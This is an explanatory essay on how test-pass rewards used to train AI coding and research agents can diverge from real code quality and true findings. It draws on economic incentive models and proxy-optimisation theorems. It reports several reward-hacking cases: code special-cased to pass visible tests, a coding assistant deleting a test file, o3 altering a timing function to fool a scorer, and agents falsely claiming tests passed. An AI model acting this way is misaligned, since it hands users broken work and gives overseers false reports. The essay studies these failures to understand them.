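# Measured scores and unmeasured quality in AI coding and research

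## What is measured in AI coding and research, and what is left out?

Coding agents and research agents are AI systems that carry out whole tasks in software and science, such as fixing a bug, adding a feature, running an experiment or writing up its result. Developers train these systems, and customers compare them, largely on scores that a machine can compute easily, above all the share of automatic tests that a piece of code passes. Such a score is a proxy, a measured quantity used in place of what the user wants. The user also wants code that works on untested cases, code that a colleague can read and change, and true findings. Raising the score may improve these unmeasured qualities or make them worse.

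### How a coding agent works

In *Agentic Much?*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) define a coding agent as a large language model (LLM) that runs in a loop, has access to tools and aims to complete a given goal. They searched 128,018 projects on GitHub, the site where many programmers keep their code, for traces of such agents, and estimated that 22 to 29 per cent of the projects had adopted one by February 2026.

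In *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents*, Valente (2026) built a small agent called Ark to show the parts of a coding agent. Its loop takes 18 lines of code. The agent works on a repository, the collection of files that makes up a software project. On each turn, the program sends the language model the task, a page of standing instructions and a record of everything done so far. The model replies with one action, and the program carries it out and adds the output to the record. Ark offers five actions: list the files, read a file, search for text, run the tests, and finish. Finishing means submitting a patch, which is a list of lines to delete and insert. Of the five actions, only running the tests shows whether the code works.

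### One check, two uses

A test suite is a set of programs that run the code and compare its output with the expected output. Benchmarks for coding agents mostly take their tests from real projects. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench* from changes that the maintainers of 12 popular Python projects had accepted, and that both resolved a reported problem and edited the project's tests. They ran the tests before and after each human-written change (the reference patch) and kept the 2,294 cases in which at least one test went from failing to passing. The agent receives the problem report and the code as it stood before the repair. Its patch counts as a success if the formerly failing tests now pass and the tests that check older functions, 51 in the median task, still pass. The benchmark score is the percentage of tasks resolved and reflects nothing else about the patch.

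Developers also use the same check to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on a family of open models, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for the variant in which an automatic check sets the score, with a fixed reward for a verified answer and zero for any other. For code, the check can be very simple. A textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), gives a teaching version that saves the candidate program beside its tests, runs them, and returns 1.0 if all pass and 0.0 otherwise.

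Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, call this training a standard stage for coding agents, and their own recipe shows how it works at full scale. On the tasks set in repositories, the reward for an attempt is

R = (requested checks passed) / (requested checks in total), if every test of existing behaviour passes; otherwise R = 0.

An attempt that satisfies 3 of 12 requested checks earns a reward of 0.25, but one that satisfies all 12 and breaks a single older function earns 0. The model attempts each task eight times. Each attempt's "advantage" is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation, and it sets the direction and strength of the update. Partial credit matters because the model learns nothing from a group whose rewards are all equal. With all-or-nothing scoring and a one-in-ten chance of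 success on each attempt, 43 per cent of groups would have eight identical rewards.

Two attempts with the same reward therefore receive the same advantage, however else they differ. In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) start from this defect, noting that a pass/fail reward gives equal credit to careful debugging and much poorer debugging if both end in a pass.

### Four ways to pass three tests

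Suppose a user supplies three tests and asks for a function that sorts a list of numbers in ascending order. The function must return [1, 2, 3] for [3, 1, 2], [4, 5] for [5, 4], and an empty list for an empty list. Here are four answers in Python.

```python
# Honest
def sort(xs):
    return sorted(xs)

# Unreadable
def sort(x):
    x = x[:]
    for q in range(len(x)):
        for z in range(len(x)):
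            if x[q] < x[z]: x[q], x[z] = x[z], x[q]
    return x

# Plausible
def sort(xs):
    return sorted(set(xs))

# Special-cased
def sort(xs):
    if xs == [3, 1, 2]: return [1, 2, 3]
    if xs == [5, 4]: return [4, 5]
    return xs
```

The honest function calls Python's built-in sorting routine. The unreadable function also sorts every list correctly, but few readers could say why, because its comparison looks backwards. A colleague who "corrects" the comparison will reverse the order of every list the program sorts. The plausible function differs from the honest one only by a call to `set`, which removes duplicates, so it turns [2, 2, 1] into [1, 2]. The special-cased function returns the right answer for the two test lists that need sorting and returns every other list unchanged.

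All four pass all three tests. If they are the four attempts in one training group, their rewards are equal, so they have no effect on the update. If the group also includes a fifth attempt that crashes and earns zero, the average reward is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.4. The crash then gets an advantage of −2 and each of the others gets +0.5, so training favours the special-cased function as much as the genuine solution.

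Automated tools were producing code that passed tests without solving the task long before language models wrote code. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers, describes a trial of GenProg, which repaired programs by simulated evolution and scored each candidate repair by the number of tests it passed. The tests for a faulty sorting program checked only that the output was in order, so GenProg's repair passed by making the program always return an empty list. Language models also write code that passes tests without solving the task, at rates that vary widely with the model and the set-up. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) give the example of a function that should recognise prime numbers but treats 7 as a special case to pass a deliberately wrong test. They also cite a developer whose coding assistant deleted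 the test file.

More tests would expose some of these problems. A hidden test on the list [2, 2, 1], which the agent could not see while working, would catch both the plausible function and the special-cased one. Real test suites have the same gaps. *CodeMidas* (2026) cites one study in which larger suites exposed wrong programs that had passed the original tests, and another that documents incorrect patches that passed SWE-bench's tests. But the unreadable function would pass any test of its output, however many lists the test covered. Tests can also reject correct work. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) found training tasks whose tests required the output to reproduce a typo from the original project.

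### What the tests leave out

The most obvious omission is behaviour on untested inputs. The next is damage to neighbouring code, which the usual test suites partly measure, since both SWE-bench and the reward of Mehta and colleagues include tests of what worked before. These tests catch only damage to behaviour that somebody thought to test. For example, a sorting function that rearranges the caller's own list, when the user expected a sorted copy, passes the three tests above but can break another part of the program that relied on the original order.

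Such tests are less able to measure readability and security. Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, reviewed 628 studies of ways to improve the quality of code written by language models and ran a large comparison of his own. On one benchmark of repository tasks, leading agents wrote working but insecure code in about four out of ten tasks. Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, surveyed more than 50 attempts at reward design and described correctness, security, efficiency and readability as competing goals that are hard to capture in one number.

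The last thing left unmeasured is whether the agent reports its work faithfully. An agent usually ends with a summary of what it changed and how it checked the result, and a busy user may read nothing else. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) reproduces a set of standing instructions that includes the rule "Only claim a test passed if you ran it." A test suite checks the code but not the summary, so an agent that breaks this rule loses no points.

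According to the Qwen Team, developers put up with such a narrow check because existing checks meet at most two of three requirements: being practical to run at the scale of training, close to what the user intends, and hard to game. Tests are practical at that scale and fairly hard to game, but they cover "only a thin layer of intent". Human experts can judge much more closely whether the work matches the intent, but having them read every training attempt would be too expensive.

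### Research agents

A research agent uses much the same tools as a coding agent. *From Reproduction to Replication* (2025), an evaluation of research agents, gives them what it describes as a standard tool set for coding agents, which lets them move around a repository, edit files, run scripts and submit a final answer. The two kinds of agent differ more in how people judge their work. When a task has a numerical result, such as the accuracy of a trained model or the running time of a program, that number is the score. When the product is a written paper, a human or machine reviewer reads it and grades it.

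The sorting function example also applies to research. An agent that claims its new version runs twice as fast as the old one may have found a better method, timed the program twenty times and reported only the fastest run, or tampered with the clock. Zhong and colleagues cite a case of clock tampering reported by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which OpenAI's o3 model altered the time function to trick the scoring program. If the agent submits a written paper, it may also never have run the experiment, and a reviewer who sees only the text may be unable to tell. The unmeasured quality in research is whether the reported result is true, which roughly means whether somebody else who repeats the work will find the same thing.

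### Complements and substitutes

Two qualities are complements if stronger reward for one also raises the other. They are substitutes if stronger reward for one lowers the other. (Economists give an exact condition, which turns on what the agent's effort costs.)

Passing the tests and sorting correctly are complements in some situations but not others. If the agent cannot see the three test lists, the practical way to pass is to write a function that sorts any list, so a stronger reward for passing improves correctness on all lists. If the agent can see the test lists and a general solution is hard to find, two lines of special-casing earn the same reward for less work, and a stronger reward may reduce correctness. The reward can also have no effect on the other quality. This could well be true of readability, since readable and unreadable functions receive the same credit.

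### Found together, or rising together?

Two questions about a score are easy to confuse: whether high scores and high quality occur in the same pieces of work, and whether quality improves when developers train harder on the score.

A hypothetical example shows how far apart the answers can be. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at the sorting function before training. Fifty pass the three tests, and 45 of those sort every list correctly. The 50 that fail are all wrong. Passing is strongly correlated with correctness, so anyone choosing among these attempts should choose one that passes. Now suppose the model is trained on the tests, and 95 of 100 new attempts pass. If it has learned to make fewer mistakes, 90 might be correct, but if it has learned to special-case the tests, only 30 might be. A developer can't predict which will happen from the correlation in the original attempts, because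 the result depends on how the model learns to pass more often.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, produced this effect in a traffic simulator where a few self-driving cars share a road with human drivers. The goal is a short total commute, and average speed is a reasonable proxy because higher speeds go with shorter commutes under ordinary driving. But when the researchers trained the cars on average speed alone, the cars blocked the motorway on-ramps. Traffic on the motorway flowed freely and raised the average speed, while the vehicles on the ramps stood still. The true score, which is the negative of total commute time, fell from about −2,300 under ordinary driving to about −57,000. The correlation had held for ordinary driving, in which human drivers rarely block a ramp indefinitely. Laidlaw and colleagues use this pattern to define reward hacking, in which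 a proxy correlates with the goal under some baseline behaviour, but training on the proxy gives a worse result on the goal than the baseline did.

A correlation between a proxy and a goal can also mislead when no one is gaming the proxy, because both may have a common cause. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) lists this among the known ways in which targets fail, since changing one may not affect the other if the link between them is not causal. For example, good programmers tend to write code that passes tests and is easy to read, but paying them per passed test will not necessarily make their code more readable.

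It is also a mistake to assume that quality has stopped improving because the score no longer correlates with it. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) describes a mathematical case in which the correlation between measure and goal shrinks to zero as the measure rises, while the expected value of the goal keeps growing. In the sorting example, once all 100 attempts pass, the score no longer varies and so cannot correlate with anything, but more of the attempts may be correct than before.

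Comparisons between models mostly show whether different measures are correlated, and their results are mixed. *AgentLens* (2026) ranked eight models by pass rate and again by the quality of the process behind their passing runs, and every model placed differently in the two rankings. But across 13 current models, Kadam found that maintainability (how easily other people can read, change and extend the code) and security both rise with capability, though efficiency does not. These correlations do not show that pushing up one measure of good code improves the rest, which Kadam tested separately. He had models revise their code repeatedly in response to a static analyser, a program that reports likely defects and style problems without running the code, and compared this with best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and keeps the highest-scoring one. Revision clearly beat best-of-n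 sampling only on the number of issues counted by the analyser it used, and a separate judge rated the revised code lower for every model.

To learn how pressure to raise a score affects quality, researchers have to train a single model to score higher and measure something outside the reward before and after. Mehta and colleagues did this by training one model on 1,700 tasks. Its pass rate rose on all six outside benchmarks, for instance from 31.0 to 43.4 per cent on DeepSWE, which asks for new features in existing projects. This is fair evidence that training a model to pass one set of hidden tests also helps it pass other people's tests. However, all six figures are pass rates, which would not distinguish the honest sorting function from the unreadable one.

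## When does rewarding the measured part raise the unmeasured part?

A school that pays teachers by exam results, or a factory that pays by the piece, rewards the part of a job that is easy to count and hopes the rest will not suffer. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991), an economics paper on pay, shows that the effect on the rest depends on whether doing more of the measured work makes the unmeasured work easier or harder for the worker (the "agent", whose employer is the "principal").

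### A job with two parts

The agent chooses t1, the effort that the principal can measure, and t2, the effort that the principal cannot. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's main illustration, a teacher spends t1 on basic skills, which a standard exam covers, and t2 on higher-order thinking, which the exam does not cover. For a coding agent, t1 could be effort spent on passing the tests and t2 effort spent on making the code readable.

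These efforts cost the agent C(t1, t2) and bring the principal a benefit B(t1, t2). The principal sees only a noisy measure of t1, namely x = t1 + ε, where ε is a random error with variance σ². The agent's pay is a fixed sum plus a1 for each unit of x. Because the agent dislikes risk, to a degree r, pay that depends partly on luck is worth less than its average. The agent's net gain is

fixed sum + a1·t1 − C(t1, t2) − ½·r·a1²·σ².

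Only the two middle terms depend on effort. The agent therefore adds measured effort until one more unit costs exactly a1, and adds unmeasured effort until one more unit costs nothing, since nobody pays for it:

C1 = a1 and C2 = 0.

Here C1 is the cost of a little more t1, and C2 is the cost of a little more t2. C11 is how fast C1 rises as t1 increases, and C22 is how fast C2 rises as t2 increases. The cross-effect C12 is how much extra measured effort raises the cost of a little more unmeasured effort.

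Now suppose the principal raises the reward slightly, by da1. Both conditions must still hold afterwards, so the changes in effort satisfy

C11·dt1 + C12·dt2 = da1
C12·dt1 + C22·dt2 = 0.

Solving the pair for dt2 gives the response of unmeasured effort to the reward:

dt2/da1 = −C12 / (C11·C22 − C12²).

The denominator is positive because Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that the cost of effort rises ever more steeply (strict convexity). The sign of C12 therefore determines whether the reward raises or lowers unmeasured effort. If C12 is negative, measured work lowers the marginal cost of unmeasured work, so the two efforts are complements and the reward raises unmeasured effort. If C12 is positive, they are substitutes and the reward lowers it. If C12 is zero, the reward does not change unmeasured effort.

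This derivation does not use the principal's benefit B. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that their solution depends on cross-effects in the agent's cost but not on those in the principal's benefit. A user may think fast code is worthless unless it is also correct, which makes speed and correctness complements for the user, but that gives an agent rewarded only for speed no reason to supply correctness.

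The benefit does matter when the principal decides how strong the reward should be. Holmstrom and Milgrom's equation 7 gives the value of a1 that maximises the joint gain of principal and agent when both efforts are positive:

a1 = (B1 − B2·C12/C22) / (1 + r·σ²·(C11 − C12²/C22)).

B1 and B2 are the benefits of one more unit of measured effort, t1, and unmeasured effort, t2. Each extra unit of t1 changes t2 by −C12/C22 units, so the numerator adds the value of that change, B2 × (−C12/C22), to B1. The denominator equals 1 when the measure has no noise, and it lowers the reward when the measure is noisy and the agent dislikes risk.

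### A worked example

Take the cost function

C = t1²/2 + t2²/2 + c·t1·t2 − t2.

C11 and C22 are both 1, and C12 is simply c. The last term, −t2, stands for the agent's own inclination to do good work: the first stretch of unmeasured effort is a pleasure rather than a burden. The agent's two conditions become t1 + c·t2 = a1 and t2 + c·t1 = 1, which give

t1 = (a1 − c)/(1 − c²) and t2 = (1 − c·a1)/(1 − c²).

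| Reward a1 | t1, t2 if c = −0.5 | t1, t2 if c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67, 1.33 | 0.00, 1.00 |
| 1 | 2.00, 2.00 | 0.67, 0.67 |
| 2 | 3.33, 2.67 | 2.00, 0.00 |

With c = −0.5, raising the reward from 0 to 1 lifts unmeasured effort from 1.33 to 2.00. With c = 0.5 the same rise cuts it from 1.00 to 0.67, and a reward of 2 wipes it out. (With c = 0.5 and no reward, the formulas give t2 = 1.33 but put t1 at −0.67. Since effort cannot be negative, the agent does no measured work, and t2 is 1.00. Measured work begins only once the reward exceeds 0.5.)

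If each unit of either effort is worth 2 to the principal and the measure is perfect, Equation 7 gives a best reward of 2 − 2c, which is 3 when c = −0.5, 2 when c = 0 and 1 when c = 0.5. Even when the efforts are substitutes, some reward can be worthwhile despite reducing unmeasured effort. At c = 0.5, the principal gains two-thirds of a unit of measured effort and loses a third of a unit of unmeasured effort. A developer who learned that test scores and readability were substitutes would have a reason to train less hard on tests, but not necessarily to stop.

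### Good work that nobody pays for

The substitution result depends on the small term −t2. Without it, and with c = 0.5, unmeasured effort is zero at every level of reward, so a stronger reward cannot reduce it. Holmstrom and Milgrom say in a note that they assume teachers would teach some thinking skills without any financial incentive. They add that such willingness makes no difference to the best contract in single-task models but can matter a great deal when there are several tasks. The result for complements does not depend on such willingness. With c = −0.5 and the term removed, increasing the reward from 0 to 1 still raises unmeasured effort from 0 to 0.67.

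In a trained model, habits from earlier training could play this part. Before reinforcement learning on tests begins, a language model has learned to continue a lot of human writing, including code with sensible names and helpful comments. Developers often train it further on examples of good answers. It therefore writes fairly readable code from the start, but training on tests does nothing to preserve this habit. If attempts without comments passed slightly more often, perhaps because they left more room for the solution, training would gradually remove the comments.

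The agent's cost of effort also needs a different interpretation, since a language model does not get tired. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan, 2026) uses a related economic model to study what a designer can get language models to produce. It treats the effort budget as the computation a language model may use on an answer, and limited ability as a restriction on which combinations of qualities the language model can produce together.

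In training, the difficulty of a solution also depends on how rarely the model produces it. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model sometimes produces, so a solution that turns up once in a million attempts is hard to reinforce, however short it is. On this reading, C12 is positive if passing the tests and tidying the code compete for a limited number of steps, and negative if working out what the code does helps with both. Either sign seems possible for the same model on different tasks.

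### When the best reward is zero

Holmstrom and Milgrom's Proposition 1 covers the case where measured and unmeasured effort are perfect substitutes for the worker. In the example, a homeowner hires a contractor to remodel a house. The homeowner can measure whether the job finishes on time but not the contractor's attention to detail, and a job done with no attention to detail is worth nothing. The contractor finds an hour spent on speed as burdensome as an hour spent on detail, so the burden depends only on total hours. The contractor is content to work up to a certain number of hours for a fixed fee.

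Under a fixed fee, the contractor works those hours and doesn't mind how to divide them, so the homeowner can ask for a sensible division. A bonus for punctuality, however small, would lead the contractor to spend every hour on finishing on time, which would make the job worthless. A penalty for punctuality would lead the contractor to spend every hour on detail and would also reduce the total. The best contract therefore contains no incentive, even if the contractor is indifferent to risk.

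The result is extreme because it depends on the assumptions that hours spent on one task don't help at all with the other, and that the job loses its value when one part is missing. Theorems on AI systems with incomplete objectives assume a similar competition for fixed resources. When the competition is milder, the best reward under equation 7 is weaker rather than zero.

### Gaming as a third action

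So far the agent can raise the score only by doing the measured part of the job. But Holmstrom and Milgrom also mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 improved her performance rating by giving her pupils answers to questions on a statewide test. She raised the scores without teaching basic skills or anything else.

Adding the option to game the tests changes the effect of greater ability. Suppose an agent faces four programming tasks. Solving them honestly takes 1, 2, 4 and 5 units of effort, while gaming the tests takes 3 units on any task. A pass is worth 10 units to the agent, so it always tries to pass, using whichever method takes less effort.

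| Agent | Honest costs | Gaming cost | Tasks passed | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Honest work costs half | 0.5, 1, 2, 2.5 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Honest work and gaming cost half | 0.5, 1, 2, 2.5 | 1.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Honest work costs half, gaming a quarter | 0.5, 1, 2, 2.5 | 0.75 | 4 | 1 |

The score is perfect in every row, while the number of tasks solved ranges from one to four. Greater ability raises quality only if it reduces the effort of honest work more than the effort of gaming. There is no general reason to expect programming skill to do this, because an agent that understands a test suite well enough to see what the user wants can also see how to pass the tests without doing it.

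When gaming is possible, a larger reward for passing can increase passes without increasing solved tasks. If a pass were worth only 2.5, the original agent would solve just the two easy tasks, because the reward would be too small to justify gaming the others. Raising the value of a pass to 10 increases passes from two to four, but the agent still solves only two tasks. The user is probably worse off, since two visible failures have become false passes (work that the check accepts although it is wrong). If gaming were impossible, the same increase would lead the agent to solve all four tasks.

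### What an evaluator can induce

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, give a general condition for getting real effort rather than gaming. Their agent divides limited effort among several actions, each of which raises one or more scores. An evaluator sees the scores but not the actions, and can turn the scores into a grade using any rule under which higher scores never lower the grade. Unlike Holmstrom and Milgrom's teacher, this agent need not want to do good work for its own sake.

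The condition compares the action the evaluator wants with its possible replacements. Let κ be the least total effort with which some mix of actions can raise every score by at least as much as one unit of effort on the wanted action does. κ can't exceed 1, because the mix can consist of the wanted action alone. If κ is below 1, the agent can replace the wanted effort with the mix, keep every score at least as high and have effort left over, so no permitted rule can induce any of the wanted effort. If κ equals 1, some weighted sum of the scores makes it optimal for the agent to put all its effort into the wanted action.

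In the four-task example, one task takes 4 units of honest effort or 3 units of gaming to pass. Three-quarters of a unit of gaming therefore contributes as much toward a pass as one unit of honest effort, so κ is 0.75 and no reward for passing will produce an honest solution. Halving both amounts leaves κ at 0.75. κ also doesn't depend on the size of the budget, so giving the agent more time would not help.

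Adding a second score can make honest work the best way to earn points. Kleinberg and Raghavan describe a student who can study, cheat on the test or copy the homework. An hour of study adds 2 points to the test and 2 to the homework, an hour of cheating adds 3 to the test only, and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework only. If the teacher grades only the test, the student will cheat, because an hour of cheating adds more to the test than an hour of study. If the teacher weights the two equally, the student will study, which earns 4 points an hour against 3 for cheating or copying (assuming points rise in proportion to effort). Matching an hour of study without studying would take 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying, or 80 minutes in total. But if cheating and copying each earned 5 points an hour, 24 minutes of each would match an hour of study, and no weighting would lead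 the student to study.

By the same reasoning, adding tests discourages tricks that an agent must repeat for each test, but not a trick that defeats them all at once. If a general sorting function takes the agent ten minutes to write and special-casing takes two minutes for each visible test, special-casing is faster with three tests, at six minutes, but slower with six, at twelve. Deleting the test file takes the same few seconds however many tests it contains.

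Kleinberg and Raghavan's result assumes that the evaluator knows how each action affects each score, which they acknowledge is a demanding premise. The developer of a coding agent rarely has a full list of the possible tricks, let alone how much effort each one takes. The problem is also harder when the developer wants several qualities at once. If a rule can induce a particular mix of actions, then for each action in the mix there is a rule that can induce it alone, but actions that can be induced separately may be impossible to induce together.

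### Pay experiments with teachers and factory workers

In the models, rewarding the measured part can either raise or lower the unmeasured part, so the direction has to be found by experiment. The largest of the economists' experiments on people considered here supports the view that the two parts are complements, meaning that rewarding one raises the other. In *Teacher Performance Pay*, Muralidharan and Sundararaman (2011) studied 300 government primary schools in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. They randomly assigned 100 schools each to bonuses for individual teachers, bonuses shared by a school's teachers, or no bonus. The bonus depended on the average improvement of a teacher's or school's pupils in mathematics and language, and averaged about 3 per cent of a year's salary.

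After two years, pupils in the bonus schools scored 0.27 standard deviations higher in mathematics and 0.17 higher in language than pupils in the comparison schools. The average of these gains, 0.22, would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 59th. Pupils in the bonus schools also scored higher in subjects that didn't count toward the bonuses, by 0.11 standard deviations in science and 0.18 in social studies. Within the rewarded subjects, they gained about as much on questions that put a familiar skill in an unfamiliar form as on standard textbook exercises. A developer would hope to see a similar pattern on hidden tests.

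Muralidharan and Sundararaman had predicted that such a result was possible, using a model in which teachers divide their effort between good practice and drilling for the exam. Bonuses can reduce learning if they pull teachers from good practice into drilling. This is less likely if teachers initially put in little effort, because an increase in total effort can outweigh the shift toward drilling. It is also less likely if drilling is nearly as useful to pupils as good practice. Both conditions seemed plausible in India, where an earlier survey had found a quarter of teachers absent on a given day and fewer than half teaching.

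The teachers' own accounts are consistent with this. Attendance did not improve, but 64 per cent of teachers in the bonus schools reported special preparation for the tests, against 32 per cent elsewhere, and more of them reported extra classes and practice tests. Once Muralidharan and Sundararaman allowed for pupils' progress in mathematics and language, being in a bonus school made little further difference to science and social studies. A negative C12 would imply that the teachers found science easier to teach, but apparently they did not. Instead, their pupils' better reading, which was part of the measured work, produced some of the unmeasured gains in science.

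The researchers had also made the reward hard to game. Outside teams ran the tests and checked pupils' identities, and a pupil who missed the final test counted as having made no progress. The researchers still found two cases of cheating in the second year, barred those involved from bonuses and left the cases out of the analysis. The favourable result therefore comes from a reward that was well protected against tampering.

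A trial in Kenya was less encouraging. *Teacher Incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2010) followed 100 primary schools, half of them randomly chosen for a programme that gave teachers prizes based on their pupils' district exam results. The prizes, such as suits and tea sets, were worth between 21 and 43 per cent of a month's salary. Scores on the rewarded exams rose, but gains on separate exams with no link to the prizes were small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Teachers came to school no more often and set no more homework, though they held more exam preparation sessions. About two-thirds of the rise in the score used to award prizes came from more pupils sitting the exam, because the prize formula gave absent pupils very low scores.

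Spare effort alone can't explain why the two trials had different results, because the Kenyan teachers were also absent about a fifth of the time. The exams may explain part of the difference. Almost all the Kenyan district exams were multiple choice, and pupils gained more on multiple-choice questions than on fill-in-the-blank questions, which Glewwe and colleagues interpreted as a sign that pupils had learned exam technique. Most of the Indian questions were not multiple choice. But the trials also differed in the form of the reward and much else, so this explanation is only plausible. The Kenyan prizes mostly failed to improve broader learning, though the trial didn't show that they harmed it.

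Clearer evidence of harm comes from Chinese factories. In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018) introduced a bonus for quantity and hired inspectors to check quality without the workers' knowledge. Workers traded quality for quantity, but the effect was statistically significant only among those whose base pay was a flat rate. In an earlier version, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2013) reported that quantity rose greatly and quality fell sharply among these workers, while among workers already on piece rates, quantity rose only a little and quality did not change. The groups may have differed because piece rates had already shifted effort from quality to quantity, leaving less for the bonus to shift. Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015) noted that most earlier studies had not found such a sharp trade-off between quantity and quality.

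## Do the theorems on incomplete objectives apply to code and research?

In the economists' models, rewarding the measured part of the work can help or harm the rest. But some theorems about AI imply that a system pursuing an incomplete list of goals will eventually sacrifice whatever the list omits. If their assumptions hold for coding agents, training on tests must eventually ruin every quality the tests miss.

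### Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, describe a person who cares about L attributes of the world and a robot that changes the world on the person's behalf. The person's utility U rises with every attribute. The robot maximises a proxy utility that depends on only J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L. Each attribute i has a lowest possible value, b_i. A state of the world s is feasible if

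C(s) ≤ 0,

where C is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute. C works like a bill: more of any good thing costs more, and the total can't exceed a limit.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use the example of a system that recommends content. The four attributes are advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. If no attribute can fall below zero, utility is highest when each is 5, for a total of 20. A system that maximises only revenue plus engagement raises those two to about 7.07 each and cuts the others to zero, for a total of about 14.1. In their simulation, utility rose at first under such a proxy, then levelled off and fell.

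By Theorem 1, if the robot's changes converge to a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value there. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, lowering it slightly would reduce C and leave room to raise an attribute in the proxy. The new state would be feasible and have a higher proxy utility, so the robot would not have finished.

However, a minimum may be tolerable, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that the outcome need not even be suboptimal. Theorem 2 gives the condition under which the outcome becomes arbitrarily bad. For every u, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u must be compact, which loosely means that a large enough change in any direction makes the world either infeasible or undesirable. If so, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility below any chosen level, provided that some omitted attribute can fall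 far enough. Without compactness, the guarantee fails for at least one proxy. Diminishing returns help make the set compact, because each further gain in a proxy attribute is worth less and requires giving up more of something else.

The condition on how far an attribute can fall matters for code. A user who can inspect a patch and reject it loses little more than time, however unreadable the patch is. An agent that can alter a company's live database could do far more damage. Theorem 2 is therefore a better guide to the database agent than to the patch, but Theorem 1 could still apply to both.

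### What if quality is needed for the score?

The proof of Theorem 1 relies mainly on the assumption that lowering an omitted attribute always makes it possible to raise a mentioned one. This is plausible when the two compete for a limited number of steps.

The assumption is false when the score depends on the omitted quality. Let p be the score and q the correctness of the code, and suppose the tests are so thorough that only correct code can pass. Then p can't exceed q, so p − q ≤ 0. The left-hand side falls as q rises, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell require their C to rise. Making the code less correct therefore lowers the highest possible score. Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan allow constraints of this kind in their model of language models, where the limits of a model's ability can tie one quality of its output to another.

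Most real tests lie between these extremes, and a small example shows what happens there. Let h be the score that an agent can obtain without any quality, and let the agent have two units of effort to divide:

p ≤ q + h and p + q ≤ 2,

with p and q at least 0 and h between 0 and 2. Adding the two inequalities gives 2p ≤ 2 + h. An agent that maximises the score therefore ends at

p = 1 + h/2 and q = 1 − h/2.

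Suppose that p and q are both 0.5 before training.

| h | Final score p | Final quality q | Change in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | +0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.75 | +0.25 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 0.00 | −0.50 |

At h = 0, quality keeps pace with the score. (Quality could reach 2 if the agent ignored the score, since passing tests takes some effort of its own.) The total loss that Theorem 1 predicts occurs only at h = 2. Between these values, training on the score raises quality if h is below 1 and lowers it if h is above 1, so the same incomplete objective can make the score and quality complements or substitutes.

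At h = 2, the agent can raise the score from 0.5 to 1.5 by using spare effort while quality stays at 0.5. After that, it has to give up quality to raise the score further. At h = 0.5, the agent can raise the score to 1 before it has to improve quality. A developer who stopped either experiment early might see a rising score and unchanged quality, and couldn't tell whether further gains in the score would lower quality or raise it.

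The value of h also depends on which quality q stands for. Good hidden tests may bring h close to zero for correctness, but h stays at 2 for readability, because a program can pass tests of its output however unreadable its code is.

### What happens at 100 per cent?

Theorem 1 assumes that the proxy can always reward a further increase, but a pass rate stops at 100 per cent. If the score in the example can't exceed 1, then at h = 2 an agent can reach the maximum with any quality between 0 and 1, so a model that began at 0.5 can stay there. The cap removes the pressure to sacrifice quality, but guarantees only that quality is at least 1 − h.

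Common training methods produce a similar effect, because the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all receive the same reward. *Too Correct to Learn* (2026) describes how optimisation stalls on tasks that the model always solves. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) simulated 6,000 very simple tasks with eight attempts at each, and the share of groups without a learning signal rose toward 100% as the tasks were mastered.

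Even so, pressure can continue in two ways. First, the model still learns from unsolved tasks, which may affect how it handles the solved ones. Second, some methods use a fixed standard instead of the group average. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) analyses a rule that gives every correct answer +1 and every wrong answer −1, so attempts earn positive credit even when all of them succeed. This rule keeps changing the model after the score is perfect, though it does not favour special-cased code over a general solution.

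The cap matters much less if developers also reward speed, brevity or low cost. If we add speed, v, to the example, the constraint becomes p + q + v ≤ 2. At h = 2, an agent that first secures p = 1 and then maximises v cuts quality to 0 to gain one unit of speed. At h = 0.5, cutting quality below 0.5 would lower the score, so speed reaches only 0.5. At h = 0, quality stays at 1 and speed at 0.

Developers reward speed when they train models to write kernels, the small programs that perform calculations on graphics chips. *AMDKernelVault* (2026) gives 0.4 points for code that compiles, 1.0 for correct output and up to 1.5 for speed. The speed term is 0.375 × (log₂ s)², where s is the speed-up, so it reaches its cap at a fourfold speed-up. Typical speed-ups in training were well below that, so making correct code faster would still have increased the reward.

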